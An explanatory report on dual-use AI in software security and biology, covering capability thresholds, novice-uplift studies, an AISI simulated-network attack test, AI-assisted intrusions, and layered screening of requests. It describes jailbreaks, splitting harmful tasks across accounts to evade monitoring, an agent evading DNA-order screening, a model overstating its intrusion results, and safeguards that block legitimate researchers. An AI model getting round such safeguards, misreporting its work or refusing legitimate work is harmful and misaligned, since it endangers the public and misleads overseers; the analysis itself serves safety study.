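# AI for vulnerability discovery and biological research: request screening, access controls and outside testing of safeguards

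## What dual use means in software security and in biology

Large AI models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, can find security flaws in a program's source code and answer practical questions about laboratory biology, including why an experiment failed. Software makers use the first ability to fix their products before attackers exploit the flaws, and scientists use the second to develop drugs and vaccines. Someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon could use the same answers. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore limit what most users can get from their strongest models in these two fields, and give fuller help to people whose identity and purpose they have checked.

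A *dual-use capability* is an ability whose outputs can help both legitimate work and serious harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, applies this idea to both fields: biological skill that leads to cures can also lower the barriers to making weapons, and security skill that protects systems can also be used in large-scale attacks. The policy covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

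Most of what a language model does is general-purpose but not dual-use in this sense. A model can translate a recipe or a ransom note, but those are different outputs, and translating the note doesn't help the kidnapper cause mass harm. In a dual-use case, the honest user and the attacker need the same output, so a developer can't withhold it from the attacker alone without a way to tell them apart.

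Misuse, unlike dual use, is something a person does. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) defines it as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. The paper distinguishes misuse from misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against the developer's intent, and from mistakes, where the system causes harm without knowing it. A model can therefore have a dual-use capability that nobody misuses, and someone can misuse a model that has no such capability, for example to commit fraud.

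Anthropic's product line illustrates the distinction. The company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards (measures that stop a model from giving users harmful help) in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), which announced the launch of the first such pair, credited these models with helping defenders secure critical software and warned that, without safeguards, people could use them to cause serious damage.

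### The vocabulary of the two fields

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone make a program do something its owner never meant to allow. An *exploit* is code or input that takes advantage of the flaw, for instance to run commands on somebody else's computer. When the program's maintainers learn of a flaw, they write a *patch*, a corrected version that users then have to install. A *zero-day* is a flaw the maintainers do not yet know about, so they have had no days to fix it. In a *penetration test*, the owner of a system hires specialists to break into it within agreed limits and report what they find.

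Defenders routinely look for vulnerabilities and write exploits, and AI has increased the volume of this work. According to BusinessToday's *An AI model that can hack?*, researchers using GPT-6 Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated them high-severity and began releasing updates.

In biology, *pathogen research* is the study of organisms that cause disease, usually to develop a vaccine, drug or diagnostic test. Its most disputed branch is gain-of-function research, in which scientists enhance a pathogen in the laboratory to learn how it might start a pandemic. *Laboratory troubleshooting* means working out why an experiment failed. People seldom learn it well from papers and mostly learn it in the laboratory from someone who has had the same failure before.

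*Biological design tools* are AI models that work on biological data such as protein structures or genetic sequences. The best-known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Some tools also propose sequences that do not exist in nature. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a Stanford team that used generative AI to design a synthetic virus. Such a design is only a string of letters until somebody makes the molecule, a step called *DNA synthesis*. Commercial suppliers make DNA for customers, and many of them screen orders for dangerous sequences.

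### The same question from two people

For example, the maintainer of a widely used program that opens image files might receive a report that a damaged file makes it crash. Many crashes are only a nuisance, and she has dozens of other reports waiting, so she asks a model for proof that this one is exploitable. With that proof, she would know to fix this crash first, and she could later use it to check that her patch works. An intruder who has read the same public report might ask for the same proof in order to attack people who have not yet updated. The two requests contain the same code and perhaps the same sentence, and a correct answer to either is a working exploit.

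A developer could give the maintainer help that stops short of the exploit, and Anthropic has drawn its line roughly there. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with those models, every Fable user can search source code for vulnerabilities. Fable 5.2's filters block exploit generation and penetration testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The maintainer can therefore get help finding the flaw but not proving that it can be exploited, which is what separates an urgent report from a trivial one. OpenAI tightened its default limits on riskier requests with GPT-6.2, and Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports the company's admission that this hampers some legitimate vulnerability research.

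Harmful requests are even harder to recognize in biology than in software security, where an exploit is at least recognizable as an exploit. For example, a researcher at a vaccine laboratory whose virus cultures keep dying might describe the procedure and ask what went wrong. A good answer would list the likely causes and suggest which to rule out first, as an experienced colleague would. Someone who wants the virus for a weapon, and whose cultures die for the same reason, would ask the same question and benefit from the same answer. He might benefit more than the researcher, because he may have no experienced colleagues to ask.

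Some requests reveal harmful intent by naming a victim or stating a wish to kill. Otherwise, the wording is weak evidence of intent, because anyone can type a false purpose and honest people often state none. An attacker who knows how software maintainers or vaccine researchers write can imitate them.

Bettelheim and Owens report on a threat assessment in which Anthropic disclosed five cases, between December 2025 and August 2026, of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Two involved gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses. Anthropic noted that intent is difficult to determine, especially when sophisticated actors hide their motives, and concluded that safe access would need "account and institutional signals" of legitimacy. It also linked the cases to state actors of concern who routinely get around its access controls. State involvement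 complicates the distinction between a laboratory and an attacker, because a real laboratory may be doing work that its government could use for either beneficial or harmful purposes.

### Where the two fields differ

The strongest argument for giving people broad access to AI help with software security is that flaws can be fixed quickly. Once a maintainer understands a flaw, a patch can follow in days, and every copy of the program can receive it. But a patch protects only those who install it, and publishing it shows attackers where to look. Biological remedies take longer. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorized the first vaccines backed by large trials that December, which was extraordinarily fast for the field. Software may end up safer on balance if a model finds flaws for everyone at once, but there is no comparable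 benefit to offset the risk of a model that helps everyone grow pathogens.

Reversibility supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. An organization can restore its systems from backups, but it cannot recall stolen data, and an attack on a hospital or a power grid can kill. OpenAI lists both fields among those where severe harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy, but the outcomes it describes differ in scale. Its worst biological case involves millions of deaths, with few societal safeguards available, because an infection keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped.

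A software exploit is purely information and can be copied for free, but a biological attacker also needs samples or synthetic DNA, equipment, and someone skilled enough to do the lab work. Each of these requirements gives someone other than the AI developer a chance to intervene. However, AI models could help an attacker get past some of these obstacles. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by SecureBio, a biosecurity group that examined the model for OpenAI, includes a test of whether an AI agent can evade the screening of DNA orders. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% on this test with all its biological safeguards removed.

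The number of honest askers matters because each of them bears the cost of a restriction. Anyone who writes or runs software has a reason to ask about its flaws. Plenty of people ask about biology too, but far fewer need detailed help with dangerous pathogens. Anthropic's adjustments fit this picture: Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% while still barring virology and toxicology as dual-use. A great deal of what it had been stopping evidently lay outside the sensitive core. (Help Net Security nonetheless described Fable 5.2 in November as blocking most biology research tasks, which is hard to square with so large a cut unless the two are counting different things.)

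Credentials also differ between the two fields. A biologist normally has an employer, a publication record and a biosafety committee that approves the experiments, all of which a developer can check. Good security researchers may be self-taught and known only by a pseudonym. Some can offer more relevant evidence, though, by proving that they control the code in question or have written permission from a system's owner to attack it. Nobody can show that kind of authority over a virus. Biological credentials establish who someone is and where they work, but the developer still has to trust them about the purpose of the experiment.

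### Protections, and the thresholds that trigger them

Developers combine several layers of protection. In a *model-level refusal*, the model declines a request because its developer trained it to. A *classifier* is a separate program that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks those in a forbidden class. *Verified access* relaxes the restrictions for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. *Monitoring* means checking a user's activity for suspicious patterns, often after the fact, and can lead to a ban. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes layers of this kind for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model of September 2026, and warns that the extra checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate defensive work.

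The layers must be stronger once a model reaches a *capability threshold*, a level of ability that the developer names in advance. OpenAI has two for each field, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds are CB-1 and CB-2, and it has a separate scale for cybersecurity. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, from the newsletter thezvi, gives the wording of the cybersecurity scale's second tier and Anthropic's latest decisions.

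| Threshold | What a model at this level can do | Position of the newest models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are here |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole making of a threat through connected equipment without human intervention | Not reached |
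| OpenAI High, cybersecurity | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Exceeded |
| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | Develop working zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are here |
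| Anthropic CB-1 | Meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon | Mythos 5.1 placed here in September 2026 |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Stand in for the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons | Not reached by Mythos 5.2 |
| Anthropic cybersecurity Tier 2 | Run cyber operations completely autonomously, developing new offensive methods and adapting to keep its foothold | Not reached by Mythos 5.2 |

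OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter version, Sol, on November 17, 2026, and Infobae reports the same two ratings for both. The rating definitions date from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising them, but OpenAI applied the same two Critical conditions in September when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, a first for its models. The 2025 text called for a halt to further development until the company had specified safeguards to a Critical standard. OpenAI said in September that it had delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and then judged them sufficient.

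A rating is only a limited measure of how much danger a model adds today. To decide whether a model rates High in biology, OpenAI compares its help with the tools available in 2021. This differs from *uplift*, which is how much more a person achieves with the model than with the best alternative available to them. Uplift shrinks when other capable models are available. A Critical rating also does not mean that every defense fails. Infobae reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, no model successfully attacked a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved.

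Whether Anthropic's newest models fall below its CB-2 threshold has become a close call. In June 2026 Anthropic kept Mythos 5 below it but called the decision much less clear than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to the company's threshold for novel weapons, made by August. In September the company placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". On Mythos 5.2, thezvi agrees with the decision but objects to the method, because scores rise with each model and Anthropic has not made clear what score would have crossed the threshold. OpenAI is nearing Critical, its own upper threshold in biology, or at least planning for it. According to the passages of its GPT-6.2 card that thezvi quotes, the company is beginning to prepare for a model at that level.

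OpenAI's and Anthropic's cybersecurity ratings are not directly comparable. GPT-6.2 Astra is at OpenAI's top level and Mythos 5.2 is below Anthropic's Tier 2, yet thezvi reports that Fable 5.2, the same model as Mythos, scores about the same as Astra on a general capability index from the research group Epoch AI. Different definitions may explain much of the gap. A model can meet OpenAI's first condition by producing exploits unaided, whereas Anthropic asks whether it can run an entire operation and withstand a defender who responds.

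## How much the models add for attackers and for defenders

An attacker gains nothing from a model's answer if he could have found the same answer elsewhere. For a task that a person either completes or doesn't, uplift is therefore a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the best alternative)

Both terms depend on who the person is and what he is trying to do. The second also depends on what else he could use, and changing that alternative can make a large uplift small or even negative.

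Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology novices hard questions to answer at a computer, either with language models or with only a web search. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology laboratories, novices scored 5.1% with a web search and 27.7% with models, a gain of 22.6 percentage points. Experts with a web search scored 22.2%, so someone who could already call on one of those experts would gain only 5.5 points from a novice with a model. Even that may overstate the gain, because the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. On a molecular biology test, the experts outscored the novices with models, 32.5% to 25.3%.

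A single document can matter as much as an expert. For a long virology design task, the researchers gave every participant the published paper behind it, and the models' advantage disappeared: participants scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. (The researchers had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so this result is weaker than the others.)

For a developer deciding whether to restrict a closed model, the most important alternative is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and whose use its maker cannot screen. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (James Zhang, 2026) cites a comparison OpenAI made in August 2025, before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. On a test of hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk, that model scored only 1.2 points below OpenAI's best closed model.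 Both may have been far more useful than a web search, but anyone with the open model would have gained almost nothing on that test by switching to the closed one. Zhang also notes that evaluators often struggle to agree on a shared baseline, which makes published uplift figures hard to compare.

### Two studies of novices in biology

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the web alone and 77 to use the web plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety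 training and a four-hour lesson in using language models, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The models ran without safety classifiers, so classifier blocks can't explain a weak result.

The five tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus standing in for a dangerous one. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The measured uplift was slightly negative, but the groups differed by only one person.

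People with models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without models. That difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but met it among participants who attended almost every session. The group with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

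The trial was too small to rule out a meaningful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. The actual rates were far lower, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates with and without models runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large drop to more than a doubling. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the procedures and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

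One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up. Each funder had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Zhang and colleagues, who tested novices on questions instead of laboratory work, found a much larger effect. Across eight sets of questions, models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and novices with models did better on seven of the eight. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold, or by about 12 percentage points.

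The design was less rigorous than the laboratory trial's. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had scientific training and programming experience, mostly did one coding task each, either with models or without. A few participants found some of the public test questions online. Some had experience evaluating language models, so they may have been better than most novices at getting useful answers from them.

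### Why high test scores and a null trial can both be right

Today's models score far higher than experts on tests like these. In SecureBio's testing, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against an expert baseline of 21.6% on the full question set. The model scored about the same on a newer version that is harder to pass by shortcuts. These scores come from a variant with its biology classifiers switched off and exclude questions the model refused, so they measure how accurate the model is when it answers, not what an ordinary user would receive. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this test but lower on two others, and SecureBio saw no distinct step change in biological capability.

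A score like this is consistent with the laboratory trial because the test measures only whether the model can answer a question that an expert has written in technical terms. In the trial, a novice had to notice the problem, describe it, recognize whether the answer was right, and then carry it out by hand, and the benefit of the model's help can be lost at each of these steps.

Novices fail to use much of the models' ability even before they enter a laboratory. On the molecular biology test that Zhang and colleagues used, novices using models scored 25.3%, about half the 49.2% that models scored alone. The novices often checked the models' answers, and may sometimes have dropped correct ones because they doubted them.

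When novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial asked for help with assembling DNA, the models frequently gave them wrong sequences and materials, and the novices had little basis for spotting the errors. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

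The length of the procedure also makes gains harder to detect. Suppose three tasks are independent and a model raises the chance of success at each from 40% to 50%. The chance of completing all three then nearly doubles, from 6.4% to 12.5%. A trial would need roughly 350 people per group to have a good chance of detecting that difference, and this one had about 77 per group.

The null result is therefore evidence against a large effect from mid-2025 models on novices, but it provides little evidence about a modest effect and even less about the models of late 2026. Better models might reduce the errors over DNA sequences and respond to a confused user with the right questions, though they still wouldn't give the user manual skill. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial was also easier than a real attempt in one important respect, because the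 participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

Neither study covers trained biologists. They can judge a model's answers and ask more precise questions, which raises the first term in the formula, but they also have colleagues and their own experience, which raises the second. There is little evidence on what current models would add for them. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a pilot in which two leading pandemic scientists tried to draw new ideas for biological threats from GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards removed. The scientists judged the model weak at combining known concepts into anything new. But they were imitating someone without specialized knowledge and using deliberately open-ended prompts, so the pilot does not show what they could have achieved with their full expertise.

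### A simulated company network

In software security, a model can carry out a whole attack on its own because no step requires physical work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, tested this on Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional research company. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim was to find out whether a model could discover and exploit a route through a carefully designed network where nobody had planted one.

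AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Its defenses included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software on the machines to detect malicious activity. The models started without login credentials and had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it.

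GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts at the simulation. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and that an infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took five hours, the figure in some headlines, and cost about $50. Twelve successes in 12 attempts is a strong result, but it doesn't prove that the model always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would produce the same record about one time in 20.

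There was also an error in the setup, and AISI has confirmed it. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services from the start, when they should have had to break into the company's outward-facing machines first. AISI described this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise", in a statement that Mathur quotes. The experiment therefore shows what these models can do once they are inside a network, and leaves open whether they could have got in. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version. (Mathur also calls the network weakly defended. AISI used that phrase for an earlier and easier simulation, The Last Ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* makes clear.)

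Several other conditions favored the models. AISI had disabled their cybersecurity safeguards, and the network had no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had also switched off some built-in Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. In a blog post quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), it nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models might do better with a larger budget, better tools or a human guide. That is a fair description of the models' skill, but a real company might fare better than the simulated network because it might have people watching for intruders.

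Separate tests suggest that the models have improved least at evading detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% success at both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52% at evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. No model in Irregular's tests got through a fully hardened target, so "hardened" evidently covers networks of quite different strength.

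Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the AISI result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks without human help.

AISI did not test how much the models would help a human attacker, so the second term in the formula is missing and these results do not measure uplift in the strict sense. If the alternative is GPT-5.6 Sol, the gain on this network is from no successes to success every time. A skilled team that could already break into such a network might mostly save time and money. A beginner might gain the most, provided they could get the model into a network and keep it from being noticed.

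### What attackers and defenders have done with the models

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a real attack of this kind, involving a much weaker model. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organizations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making a few key decisions. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the model sometimes overstated its results, for example by reporting login details that did not work.

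A state-backed espionage group can break into networks without AI. Claude's most plausible contribution was labor, which let a few people pursue many targets at once. Anthropic could not observe what the group would have achieved without Claude, and outsiders have had to rely largely on the company's own account. The Jakarta Post mentions more recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but that description alone doesn't show how much the AI contributed.

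For defenders, the corresponding measure is the number of flaws they fix with a model minus the number they would have fixed without it. Developers mostly publish the number of flaws found, which is larger. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and software maintainers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public. The company said the model had already found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It said more than 99% of these vulnerabilities did not yet have patches.

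OpenAI's Codex Security, a tool that scans code for flaws and proposes fixes, raises a similar difficulty. When OpenAI released a preview in March 2026, it reported 792 critical findings and more than 10,000 high-severity ones from a month of scanning. Scanner findings still have to be confirmed and then repaired. The 81 Firefox flaws that researchers found with GPT-6 Cyber are stronger evidence, because Mozilla assessed them itself and began shipping updates. However, Mozilla's engineers might have found some of them by other means.

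Attackers can also use AI to work backwards from a published fix to the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Firefox's developers publish some security fixes before users receive the update that contains them. The researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who use AI to find and fix more flaws will publish more fixes for attackers to study, so delivering updates quickly matters more than it used to. The NCSC now advises organizations to patch within hours rather than days.

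### How long a restriction can help

GLM-5.3 is free to download, so no developer can decide who uses it. Restrictions on a closed model therefore hold back a capability only until an open-weight model has it too. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that, on its index of general capability, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In July AISI estimated the gap in cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it on short tasks and one released nearly seven months before it on longer simulated attacks.

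| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates all put the gap at a matter of months, but they use different tests, so they don't establish whether it is shrinking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release, but still significantly behind the strongest closed American models. AISI adds that it cannot predict from its July figure how quickly open models will reproduce the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.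 If a lag of four to seven months holds, open-weight models would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027 and GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June. Haigh similarly expects open models with comparable cybersecurity skills during 2027.

The case for restricting closed models is that defenders can fix many flaws in a few months. AISI calls this gap a "preparation time". While only vetted defenders can use the strongest model freely, they can repair the flaws it finds, and those repairs hold against every later model. Each new closed model gives defenders another head start, for as long as the gap lasts.

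But the months have to cover the whole process, from finding a flaw to installing the patch on the last machine. A browser that updates itself can be patched in that time, but hospitals and factories often run equipment that they can't easily take offline, and some old systems no longer receive patches at all. The Glasswing figures suggest that even well-resourced maintainers can receive reports of flaws faster than they can fix them. The Firefox experiment shows that attackers don't have to wait for an open model to match the most capable models, and the open models are cheap. AISI put the price of one long simulated attack at about $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model.

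Open models also help defenders, including those who would not qualify for special access to a closed one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic also quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its own.

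Both answers are right, but for different software. A restriction of four to seven months helps a lot when a program's maintainers have access to the restricted model and can deliver updates quickly. It helps much less with systems that nobody will patch in that time, which the NCSC wants organizations to replace or take offline. In either case, the benefit of restricting a capability falls as open models acquire it, while the burden on legitimate users remains. A developer would therefore need to review each restriction as open models improve.

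In biology, where remedies take longer, a restriction mainly delays general access to a capable model. The delay may be shorter or longer than in cybersecurity. AISI warns against applying its cybersecurity figures to other fields, and OpenAI's August 2025 comparison, which showed a gap of 1.2 points, covered only one kind of test. A delay still has some value, particularly if governments and DNA suppliers use it to improve order screening, which works whichever model an attacker has used.

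## Screening requests by refusal, classifier and monitoring

A developer that restricts a capability has to judge each request separately, usually within seconds and from little more than its text. No single filter does this reliably, so OpenAI and Anthropic each use several. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's filters in enough detail to follow a request through them.

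### One request through the layers

Suppose the vaccine researcher whose virus cultures keep dying works on a respiratory virus. She describes her procedure to GPT-6 Astra and asks what went wrong.

As a first safeguard, OpenAI trains the model to withhold certain biological help. The model can still answer in part, for example by explaining in general terms why cell cultures fail while leaving out the specific corrections. Because a partial answer can be safe, OpenAI measures whether the response is safe. On OpenAI's biology test prompts, GPT-6 Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests and 97.0% of dual-use ones, compared with 94.3% and 91.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of benign requests it did not refuse was 97.8%, slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol's 98.9%.

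A model that refuses a request still has the knowledge to answer it, and a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should withhold, can bring that knowledge out. OpenAI trains the refusals separately from its classifiers so that both are less likely to fail on the same request. If the model lets 3% of dual-use requests through and a classifier misses 5% of what it reads (an invented figure), only 0.15% get past both, provided the failures are unrelated. If the wording that gets a request past the model always gets it past the classifier too, the figure is 3%.

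An input classifier reads the researcher's question, and an output classifier reads the model's answer. The output classifier has more information, because it can check whether the answer contains detailed corrections. But it has to process the answer as fast as the model generates it, and may have to cut the answer off partway through.

Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers on examples it generates from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow or block. The company can cover a new field by writing a new list. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the company did this for dangerous chemistry.

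Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of computing power, so Anthropic and OpenAI both run a lighter check first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that monitors every exchange with a very simple calculation on the model's internal activity. It sends suspicious exchanges to a full classifier, which Anthropic built from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. For GPT-6 Astra, a fast classifier identifies conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A "safety reasoner", a model trained for the purpose, then compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's internal activity and can pause an answer on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether it can continue.

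OpenAI gives troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment as an example of help that this system restricts beyond what the model is trained to refuse. The researcher would therefore probably get no detailed answer, even if the model had started writing one. OpenAI would say that the system had worked as designed, but for her it is a *false block*, a legitimate request that a safeguard stops.

The published refusal rates look very low. In the 2025 paper, adding the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, or about 19 more refusals. The 2026 system refused 0.05% of real queries, or one in 2,000. These figures are not strictly comparable because the first counts conversations and the second counts single queries. The 2025 paper calls the extra computing "moderate". The 2026 paper puts it at 3.5% relative to the last-generation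 system, which does not mean that it adds 3.5% to the price of an answer.

After blocking a request, a developer can offer the user a weaker model. This model is less useful to an attacker, so an honest user can still get some help at lower risk. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) reproduces a Claude Code error message from April 2026 that advised users who kept hitting blocks to switch manually to Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. For accounts it rates as higher-risk, OpenAI instead keeps the same model, GPT-6 Astra, but switches it to a stricter setting that refuses most dual-use cybersecurity work.

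Flags also accumulate on an account. Once the account passes a certain level of risk, OpenAI reviews it with further automated tools and, in some cases, a human reviewer. The company may then add monitoring, invite the user to apply for verified access, restrict what the account can do, or ban it. Repeated requests for help that the policy prohibits count against an account, so an honest researcher who keeps rephrasing her question after each block could look more suspicious than she did at the start.

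In biology, OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring patterns of use. *Risky Business*, an article from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports OpenAI's finding that developing a successful biological weapon would probably take weeks or months of repeated questions. OpenAI therefore worries less about a single answer getting past one layer of safeguards, since an attacker would need many. This reasoning is weaker in cybersecurity, where a single working exploit may be enough. OpenAI also acknowledges that an attacker can split a harmful task into individually permissible steps and spread them over several sessions and accounts.

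### Prohibited use, dual use and the proof of a bug

In July 2026, Anthropic's help page *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* listed two categories of cybersecurity activity that Anthropic blocks. *Prohibited use* covers activities that are almost always malicious and have little or no defensive use, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. Anthropic blocks these by default, and the ordinary application for verified access does not unlock them. *High-risk dual use* covers activities that defenders also need, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and building offensive tools. Anthropic blocks these too, but defenders can apply to have the block lifted.

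In October Anthropic replaced its single level of verified access with three. The December version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists what remains forbidden at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, the mass destruction of data, and any request with stated malicious intent. All users of Anthropic's general models, verified or not, can review code for security, look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, and patch known problems.

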